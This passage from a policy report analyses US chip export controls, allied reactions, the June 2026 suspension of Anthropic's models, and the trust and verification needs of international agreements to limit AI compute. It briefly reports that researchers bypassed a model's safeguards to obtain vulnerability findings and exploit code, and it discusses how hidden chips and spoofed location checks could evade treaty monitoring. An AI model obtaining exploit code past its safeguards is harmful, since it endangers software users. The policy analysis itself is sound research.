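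Evidence for the first reading is thinner. Shen's remark supports it directly, but he no longer works for the government. A state that trusted its partner completely might still deliver slowly to keep its leverage, and the short renewal and the guidance against the H20 are also compatible with such trust. Neither government appears to have offered the other a large, irreversible concession on technology, so there is no refusal to examine.

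The record gives each side reason to doubt that the other will refrain from new restrictions. Washington has not brought back the software curbs or the Affiliates Rule since suspending them. But it issued the Affiliates Rule less than three months after lifting the software curbs, and the remote-access rule a week after renewing the truce. China likewise followed the July exchange with much wider rare-earth controls in October. A Chinese official could reasonably believe an American promise not to bring back a named restriction and still expect a different one. In the experiment by Cebul and his co-authors, respondents trusted China less when it had previously returned to Vietnam with further demands.

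Trading away new restrictions also rewards governments for creating them. The two governments lifted or suspended the software curbs, the Affiliates Rule and China's October controls within about six weeks of announcing them. If each government expects a concession for removing a restriction, it has a reason to impose another before the next round of talks. The other side then has less reason to believe that any concession will end the pressure.

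The AI dialogue has avoided this problem so far because it requires very little. Either country can report an incident without giving up chips, admitting inspectors or slowing its developers, and either could leave without losing much. China's continued support for the dialogue after two rounds of American restrictions in the autumn of 2026 is good evidence that it still wants to talk, but reveals little about whether China would rely on an American promise.

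## How have allies and non-aligned states responded?

Most third states have obeyed the American rules, kept buying American chips and asked Washington for better terms. Malaysia and Singapore complained that the November 2026 rule was unclear or reached too far, while the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia tied themselves more closely to American supply. European politicians have talked most about American unreliability, but a June 2026 restriction on AI models alarmed them more than any chip rule.

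### Malaysia and Singapore ask for clearer rules

Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have faced three different American policies in under two years. BIS announced caps on their purchases in January 2025, stopped enforcing the rule in May, and in November 2026 issued a new rule requiring a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to all five. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) names Malaysia and Thailand among the places where Chinese companies train their models in foreign data centres.

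The caps were unpopular. In *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, Bean notes that partner countries criticised the lack of consultation and that the rule's end looked like a respite for the middle tier. Malaysia continued to attract investors, with RM123.5 billion going to data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Some of the projects relied on demand from Chinese companies, which may also have bought chips directly while BIS was not enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. One industry source told the South China Morning Post that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, in places such as Malaysia, during that year.

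In July 2025 the Malaysian government began to require its own permits for sending American AI chips on to other countries, rather than simply benefit from the gap in enforcement.

Lenders were nervous before BIS released the November rule. Banking executives said on 13 November, three days before the release, that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The smuggling scandal had broken and the industry expected new controls, so the banks chose to wait, like the hypothetical Indian company with its data centre. Halted deals can resume, so it is too early to call these projects lost, and the same is true of part of the AI cloud business that SemiAnalysis counts as delayed or cancelled.

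Malaysia's first response was to comply. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that on 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should follow the new restrictions. He also asked Washington to explain the licences and the rules on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Once he had the official requirements, he planned to pass them on to all approved data centre projects, which Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) numbered at 117. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for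 American firms* (2026).

Within hours of the announcement, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring with American officials how to arrange "trusted access" for Singaporean firms (Garekar 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Garekar points out that the exemption for American companies creates a two-tier market in Singapore. Singapore's home affairs ministry separately complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations into chip diversion, despite repeated requests.

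Singapore worried most about its own reputation. Its government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

These are complaints about a strict and confusing rule. Neither government accused the United States of breaking its word, but Washington had promised them nothing. Both also need American licences, so they have good reason to keep quiet about any doubts. The halted loans are better evidence that unstable rules cause harm, although the banks were also reacting to a criminal scandal.

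### The Gulf makes its own deals

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, the same week the Trump administration abandoned the rule, Trump visited both countries and announced large chip sales.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips announced | 500,000 Nvidia chips a year through 2027 (preliminary) | "Several hundred thousand" Nvidia and AMD chips |
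| Data centres planned | A 5-gigawatt campus | 2,200 megawatts |
| Main local company | G42 | Humain |
| Known terms | Equal investment in US data centres, limits on cooperation with China | Alignment with US technology rules |
| Early US approval for the local company | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips, November 2025 |

The Emirati deal had unusual terms. The UAE agreed to pay for AI infrastructure in the United States "at least as large and powerful" as its own, and American cloud companies would own and operate most of the computing power in the UAE, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Five gigawatts could power about 2.5 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The administration said the contracts contained strong security standards but published few details, and Bean could only assume that both Gulf states had promised to limit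 Chinese access.

The first approvals were much smaller than the announcements. In November 2025, six months after Trump's visit, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each if they met security and reporting requirements. American companies building in the UAE get separate licences. Microsoft said that month that it had installed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there under Biden, and that it had received licences in September for the equivalent of another 60,400. Together, these equal only about 26,000 H100s by processing performance. If an American promise were weakening, a buyer would first notice it in the gap between approvals and deliveries.

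The UAE is the best example of how reversals do not always drive third states away. After Washington announced a cap on chip exports and dropped it within four months, the UAE planned to depend on American chips for one of the largest data centre sites in the world. G42 had already given up an alternative supplier in 2024, when the Biden administration required it to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms as a condition of working with Microsoft.

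But the Gulf states also benefited from the reversal, so they had less reason than others to resent it. They may have judged that a deal with Trump himself was worth more than any published rule. The terms also give the UAE some protection. If its investment in the United States keeps pace with chip deliveries, it can stop investing if deliveries stop, just as China can stop issuing rare-earth licences. Cutting off the chips would also hurt the American cloud companies that run the data centres, and they would presumably complain to the White House.

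Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, at home and abroad, and has trained its own family of models, Falcon. But the chips and much of the hardware expertise are still American, so the UAE is not independent and American export law still applies.

### The June 2026 model directive

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released its newest AI model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

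Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, unless it obtained a licence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

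The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested less capable models, including some from its competitors, and found that they could do the same. It called the order a misunderstanding and objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

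Access returned in stages, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates as follows:

- On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, 19 days after the order.

Foreign governments and companies were the last to get access. The letter of 26 June referred to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government early access to powerful new models and some of its own compute for testing them. The US government also asked OpenAI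 to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The order controlled AI models rather than chips, so it did not stop anyone from buying Nvidia processors or reduce the computing power of data centres abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model. The order went further than the Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on model weights because it restricted the use of a model even when the weights stayed with the company. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, American officials had not generally treated remote use of software as an export before.

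The episode is still relevant to chips because the Commerce Department used the same law and the same kind of private letter as it did with Nvidia in 2022. A foreign buyer could reasonably conclude that a letter could stop chip deliveries just as quickly.

### "Never really felt"

The order arrived three days before the G7 leaders met in France. President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger of advanced models, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026). He also asked Trump not to keep the best models for Americans. He and the other leaders, along with several technology executives, explored a way for "trusted partners" to use them (Bloomberg Government, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026).

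The European Commission made a similar complaint. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country's AI capability was now the central question for national security. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, relayed a sharper criticism that Canadians had lost access to American models while loopholes still let the chips behind them reach China.

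Most of the harshest language came from people who did not have to negotiate with Washington. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, cites a former French prime minister and a French presidential candidate, who both warned that whoever controls a technology can also unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep relying on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that many of those who spoke up did not mention the United States directly.

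Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that dependence on the United States was something "we have always known, but never really felt". Europeans already feared American power over their technology, but in June they revised their estimates of how likely Washington was to use that power against allies and how little warning it would give. The episode therefore probably lowered trust, even though Washington had broken no agreement and reversed itself within three weeks.

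Allies still asked for access. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing after the models had returned, recommend that states without their own frontier AI companies negotiate guarantees of access. This advice makes sense only if an American guarantee is still worth something. Iran also kept asking for a guarantee in 2021 and 2022, because it trusted the United States so little. A state can therefore seek a promise from a government it distrusts.

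### European plans and European capacity

Europe's main plan for its own computing power was not a response to the June order. The European Commission published the plan, its technological sovereignty package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package proposes to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and aims for about €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. "We cannot afford to depend on others," said the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. She was describing a fear of depending on anyone, which even perfectly consistent US policy would not remove.

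The French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, blamed Washington by name. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026), published on 15 June, called the order a further step towards making it normal for governments to cut off foreign services, and proposed measures to increase European autonomy. In the full note, the Council added that the American government's vision "closely mirrors the Chinese approach", in which the state asserts control.

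Europe has announced far more than it has built. The Commission had not said how it would finance the €422 billion. Only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. A separate EU programme, InvestAI, aims to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Even five would together hold fewer processors than Colossus 2, a single American site with about 550,000.

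Some European institutions had already replaced American products before the June order. The European Parliament switched its search engine from Google to the French company Qwant, and Germany, France and the Netherlands moved some public-sector systems away from Microsoft. But these changes involved ordinary office software, which is far easier to replace than advanced chips.

The gigafactories would also have to import their processors. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it concluded that building national data centres mostly moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. A European company that replaces an American cloud with its own Nvidia chips protects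 the services it runs today, but is just as exposed as before to a rule that stops it from buying the next generation of chips.

More chips would not have helped much in June either, because a hospital that had lost Fable 5 needed another model, and Europe had none at the same level. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries should settle for a cheaper kind of independence by running open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, on domestic machines. They estimate the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and their gap with the leading models has narrowed since Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. But Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models that month, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies.

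Europe has spent money before to guard against losing access to American technology. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, at great expense, even though the GPS signal remained available. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to make allies build alternatives. If they are right, Europe would have done part of its spending on compute even if the chip rules had never changed.

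### Dutch and Japanese machines

The Netherlands and Japan matter because they sell machines to chipmakers. In January 2023 both agreed with the United States to restrict sales to China. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Dutch government did the same for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines in September. It had already blocked exports to China of ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch widened their controls again in September 2024 and April 2025.

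The Trump administration then allowed H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Elly Rostoum, commenting alongside Cytera and other CEPA fellows, argued that by doing so the administration was telling the Dutch government and ASML "you're on your own". She asked why Europeans should give up sales of lithography machines if Washington was willing to sell export licences.

Rostoum's question is fair, but it is a prediction about incentives, and Rostoum does not point to any Dutch decision to relax the controls. There is also reason to expect the Dutch and Japanese controls to survive, because Washington had loosened its rules on finished chips, not on the machines that make them. Two weeks after Trump confirmed the H20 payments, BIS tightened its policy on machines by withdrawing the South Korean companies' authorisations in China. A government that wanted to follow the American example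 would therefore have kept its equipment controls. Jack Galloway, another contributor to the same set of comments, thought the Trump administration was unlikely to drop its opposition to sales of ASML's best machines.

Allied cooperation would face a harder test if Washington traded away its controls on chipmaking equipment in a deal with Beijing. The Dutch would then have lost sales for years to support a policy that Washington itself had given up. There is no evidence yet of how they would react.

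### Signing up anyway

Other countries have kept making agreements with Washington. Pax Silica, a US-led alliance launched in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals among partners and to counter China. South Korea is a member, although BIS had withdrawn Samsung's and SK Hynix's authorisations only months earlier. India joined at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a year after the Diffusion Rule had put it in the middle tier. The EU was preparing to join when the June order arrived.

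South Korea joined Pax Silica despite having the clearest complaint about the reversals, which suggests that they have not wrecked American credibility. But joining required little of it, and Pax Silica does not guarantee anyone a supply of chips. A better test would be whether members spend their own money in reliance on an American promise, as the UAE plans to do. According to a CEPA commentary, the model ban sent European and Asian customers towards "less erratic" suppliers, but there is much less sign of this in chips, where no other supplier could replace the American ones at the same scale.

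National spending can be a poor measure of trust in the United States, as Japan's case shows. Japan and the UAE together account for over two-thirds of the disclosed investment in the Center for a New American Security's index, and Japan is paying for domestic models and compute to fall back on. Yet the Diffusion Rule largely exempted Japan, Japan belongs to Pax Silica, and its firms remain deeply integrated in American supply chains. Its government may be guarding against a reversal in American policy, a war over Taiwan that would stop TSMC's factories, or falling behind in AI.

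## How much trust would an agreement to limit compute need?

A government can distrust the United States and still be right to join an agreement with it if it would lose little from a US withdrawal. How reliable a partner needs to be depends on how much the government gains while the agreement lasts and how much it would lose if the partner left.

### The joining condition

Let *b* now stand for what a state gains in each period that the agreement holds, compared with having no agreement. Let *L* be what it loses if its partner abandons the agreement, which happens with probability *q* in each period. The state should join if its expected gain exceeds its expected loss:

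(1 − *q*)*b* > *qL*, which is the same as *q* < *b*/(*b* + *L*).

With *b* = 1 and *L* = 4, the state can accept a chance of up to 0.20 per period that its partner abandons the agreement. If the state would learn of an exit sooner and could restart its own AI programme in time to avoid most of the damage, so that *L* falls to 1, the acceptable chance rises to 0.50, even though the partner is no more trustworthy.

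In the earlier updating example, three reversals raised the observer's estimate of the chance of another from 0.19 to 0.37. With *L* = 4, that observer would narrowly have agreed to join before the reversals but would refuse after them. With *L* = 1, it would join either way. At 0.37, it would join only if the potential loss were no more than about 1.7 times the gain from one period.

The limit is the same for long and short agreements, as long as *b*, *L* and *q* stay constant and the state can reconsider each period.

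The condition leaves out secret cheating, and it treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a large chance of a small one, which few defence ministries would accept. It also assumes that *b* is positive. If Salib is right that China would reject terms that kept it permanently in second place, then *b* is negative for China on those terms, and even a perfectly reliable United States could not persuade it to join.

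Treating *q* and *L* as independent is another simplification. In a race, one side's loss from an exit is often the other side's gain, so a state that reduces its exposure also gives its partner less reason to leave. Aarne and Petrie (2025) make this argument in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* about agreements that both sides can check. Sudden defection may be easier under such an agreement, but the other side can respond immediately, so the defector gains a smaller lead.

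### What inspectors could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verifying a compute limit into three tasks: bringing new chips under monitoring, making sure monitored chips are used within the rules, and finding hidden chips.

New chips are the easiest to control. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip there and follow it through packaging and shipping to a registered data centre, and every firm along the way would document the handover. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production, since a factory for such chips would be too large and complex to build secretly today.

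At the data centre, inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with the registry. Cameras and jointly monitored gates, which American and Soviet inspectors used at missile plants, would show whether anyone removed chips between visits. A chip could also prove its location remotely by answering signals from servers around the world. The signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is close to the server. But the chip has to sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could use it to answer from a different chip. Scher and Thiergart think a reliable version of this location check would take two to four years to develop.

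Checking what the chips are doing is harder. One method is to account for how their time is used. The draft superintelligence treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours a month, so its operator would have to account for more than 90 per cent of them to rule out a violation that month. A country with a million such chips would have to account for 99.9 per cent. Verification therefore gets harder as the world's stock of compute grows, even if the cap stays the same.

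Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to confirm what an operator reports:

- Inspectors repeat part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. This requires access to code and model weights, which governments may consider among their most sensitive secrets.
- Engineers divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors need not see any code, but the limits could also block permitted uses such as generating video.
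- Inspectors measure how much power the chips draw during an approved task and look for departures from that pattern later.

A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would record the traffic between a whole computing cluster and the outside world as evidence for later checks. It does not cover undeclared clusters.

Researchers disagree about how soon states could verify an agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that they could start now by placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with permission to read work logs and internal messages. Ansari agrees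 that physical inspection is ready to use, but points out that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspections would also expose companies and governments to the kind of spying that Coe and Vaynman think makes arms control so rare.

### Chips that nobody declared

Hidden chips are the weakest point of an agreement to limit compute. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

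Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, and missed every smaller one in the sample. How much the missed sites matter depends on the compute cap. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only four name a cap, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The times below assume H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed.

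| Hidden H100s | What an outsider might see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 4 weeks | 80 years |
| 10,000 | A cooling plant too big for its building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |

To break the high cap, a violator would need a site so large that intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding it, while a few hundred chips in an ordinary warehouse would be enough to break the low cap. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out if a government tries hard to hide them, though their figures come from public research and intelligence agencies may do better.

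Better algorithms make the problem worse because they force the parties to lower the cap. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt would therefore also have to restrict some research. He lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready and others may be undesirable.

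### Why verification can't stop an open exit

All these methods reduce the risk that a party will cheat but do little about the risk that it will leave the agreement. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study, and Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the detection of a violation.

Verification still helps after a state leaves the agreement. The remaining state knows how many chips its former partner had and where they were, so it can judge how fast it needs to respond. If the partner expels the inspectors before announcing that it is leaving, the expulsion serves as a warning.

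A notice period is supposed to provide more time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes 12 months, during which the departing state would have to help the others certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, so that if a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, members could restart before it finished a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build. A longer notice period gives more protection to the states that stay and less to the one that wants to leave, but no length protects anyone from a government that ignores it.

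Finke assumes that the parties have no technical means to stop each other's development. In that case, he thinks, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The record of reversals would then matter more, because the agreement would rely on reputations that the reversals may have damaged.

Some of the people who have worked longest on a detailed agreement worry more about countries leaving it than about cheating. In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China slow AI development together under inspection. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, estimates that such a deal has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, and that there is about a 20 per cent chance of a covert project overtaking the deal or being on course to do so.

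A 50 per cent chance of breakdown over ten years, spread evenly, is about 6.7 per cent a year. Under the joining condition, a state should accept that risk if its loss from an exit would be less than about 14 years of the agreement's benefits. A government that expected to fall behind permanently might put its loss much higher. The percentages are personal judgements, and they assume that both governments already want the deal.

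### Why a pause gets more fragile

A pause can become harder to sustain even if both sides obey it perfectly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, close to the seven-month gap Finke cites between American and Chinese models.

The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower soon has fewer ideas left to copy and has to rely more on its own research. In the simplest version of the model, it catches up after

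*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months,

where *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

During a pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so *a* doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore needs less time to catch up. It needs 12 months if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it starts after one year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two, although the gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause.

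The catch-up time is the leader's response window, less any delay in restarting its programme. Gan then asks whether monitoring can deter cheating within that window at a price both countries would pay. Suppose monitoring uncovers secret programmes at an average rate of *m* per month. It then catches a cheater within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race, which is also what a cheater gets when caught. A country complies if

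2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*),

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this maximum gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

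The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, after which the agreement no longer pays. Other assumptions move that date:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
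| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The figure of 31.8 is where the example ends. After that, the planned 36-month pause would finish before a cheater could catch up.

Gan calls the calibration illustrative, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. He chose the payoffs and monitoring costs himself, and took the six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario. When he used that scenario's much higher risks of catastrophe, the agreement worked only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a cheater, so its threat to restart would not be believable.

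The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat, but in Gan's simulation a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first. His threshold only makes cheating unattractive, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, since it follows from growing compute and held in every variant that had a window.

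Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a related argument about a deal that collapses openly. Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. The plan estimates that AI systems that improve AI could then progress about 25 times faster, so a year of change would take about two weeks. Forethought would rather start by banning new computing capacity and letting software improve slowly. Plan A's supporters want the extra compute because it lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. In Gan's model, a freeze on compute would keep the response window from shrinking, but it would also stop countries from building data centres for ordinary business.

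Large sales of H200s to China would make a later pause harder to police, because the closer China comes to the United States in compute, the less time Washington has to respond if China cheats. But export controls strict enough to keep China well behind would give it less reason to sign an agreement.

### The same doubt matters more later

Chinese officials judging an American promise would care about how long China has to respond if the United States restarts first. Gan's main example fixes this window at 12 months. In a variant, he lets it shrink as compute grows, assuming that the leader wins once it has made as much progress as it would in the first 12 months at full speed. China's window then falls to 7.02 months after one year and 3.86 months after two, shrinking faster than the American window.

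We can use the joining condition to work out how this changes the trust needed. We assume that China's loss from an American exit, *L*, is inversely proportional to China's response window and starts at 1, and that *b* stays at 1.

| Month of the pause | China's response window (months) | China's loss, *L* | Highest *q* it should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 7.02 | 1.7 | 0.37 |
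| 24 | 3.86 | 3.1 | 0.24 |

In an example with invented numbers, Chinese officials who put the chance of an American exit at 0.19 per period could stay in the agreement for about 30 months. If they put it at 0.37, they should still sign, but leave after about 12 months. A record of reversals that raised their estimate this much would therefore shorten the pause by about a year and a half, but not prevent it.

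The pause could be even shorter, because American officials can do the same calculation. If they expect China to leave after a year, they have a reason to leave first, so China should raise its estimate of *q* from the start. A new president is also more dangerous late in a pause than early. If an administration left in the first month, both countries would be roughly where they started, but if it left two years later, China would have a third as much time to respond.

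### Which promises need the most trust?

The joining condition also applies to promises to supply chips or share information. The figures below are again invented, and those for supply come from the earlier example of a buyer building data centres around a foreign supplier's chips.

| Commitment | What the partner's exit costs | *b* and *L* | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Ground lost in AI, perhaps permanently | 1 and 4 | 0.20 |
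| Supply | Data centres that can't expand as planned | 5 and 4 | 0.56 |
| Transparency | Secrets that the partner has already learned | 1 and 0.5 | 0.67 |

A promise of restraint needs the most trust because the loss if the other side breaks it can be irreversible and grows while the agreement lasts. Each side also has to trust the other, and Washington's doubts about Beijing are at least as strong as Beijing's about Washington. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. Inspections could partly answer that objection by showing whether China had paused, but they couldn't show whether it would still be pausing a year later.

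A buyer that has been promised chips hardly needs verification, since it will notice if they don't arrive. Almost all its risk comes from an open change of policy, and it has more to lose with every data centre it plans around future deliveries. The supplier does need inspections, to make sure the buyer isn't passing chips on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar et al.) sets out checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. These would help the buyer too, because a supplier that can see where its chips are has one less reason to cut off deliveries.

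A transparency agreement usually needs less trust that the partner will stay than a compute limit does. If the United States stopped reporting its training runs, China would lose a source of information but would not fall behind in AI as a result. The United States would keep whatever China had already told it, whether or not it left the agreement. China would therefore have to worry more about how the United States used the information than about how long it stayed. The loss could be far greater than in the table if inspectors entered data centres that did military work, and close to nothing for a channel that only reports AI accidents.

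The chip record is most informative about supply promises, for which even a *q* of 0.37 is well within the limit of 0.56. It is weaker evidence about restraint, but restraint requires much more trust. In the updating example, when the observer saw only a one-in-four chance that the United States treated treaties like licensing rules, it still estimated *q* at 0.23, slightly too high for an agreement with a limit of 0.20.

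## What could make a compute commitment outlast a change of policy?

A promise about compute is most durable when the state has already carried it out. Chips in a buyer's data centre keep working after an American election, whereas one president can end a treaty with a letter. Governments can also strengthen a promise through domestic law, through the terms of the agreement, or by leaving something valuable in another country's hands. Each of these methods can be judged by who could reverse the commitment, what they would lose by reversing it, how soon others would know, and how much useful flexibility the promising state gives up.

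### Hard to join, easy to leave

A US treaty is the hardest kind of commitment to enter, because it needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but it is much easier to leave. The Constitution doesn't say who may end a treaty. When President Carter decided to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without settling the question. Later presidents withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties on their own authority.

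Congress has tried to slow such exits. In 2019 it required the administration to notify it 120 days before announcing a withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. A stricter law from 2023 forbids a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It's uncertain whether that law would stop a determined president.

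A president can also sign an executive agreement alone, but a successor can drop it just as easily. Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary law, with a majority in each chamber, as it does for most trade deals. If the president then withdraws, the American law implementing the agreement stays in force until Congress repeals it, unless the law contains a clause that ends it automatically. For a supply guarantee, such a law could oblige BIS to license the promised chips even if a new president disliked the deal. It would also have to let exporters sue, because courts have little power to review export controls.

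### The chip bills in Congress

Congress is close to putting part of US chip policy into statute. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, who gives their main terms:

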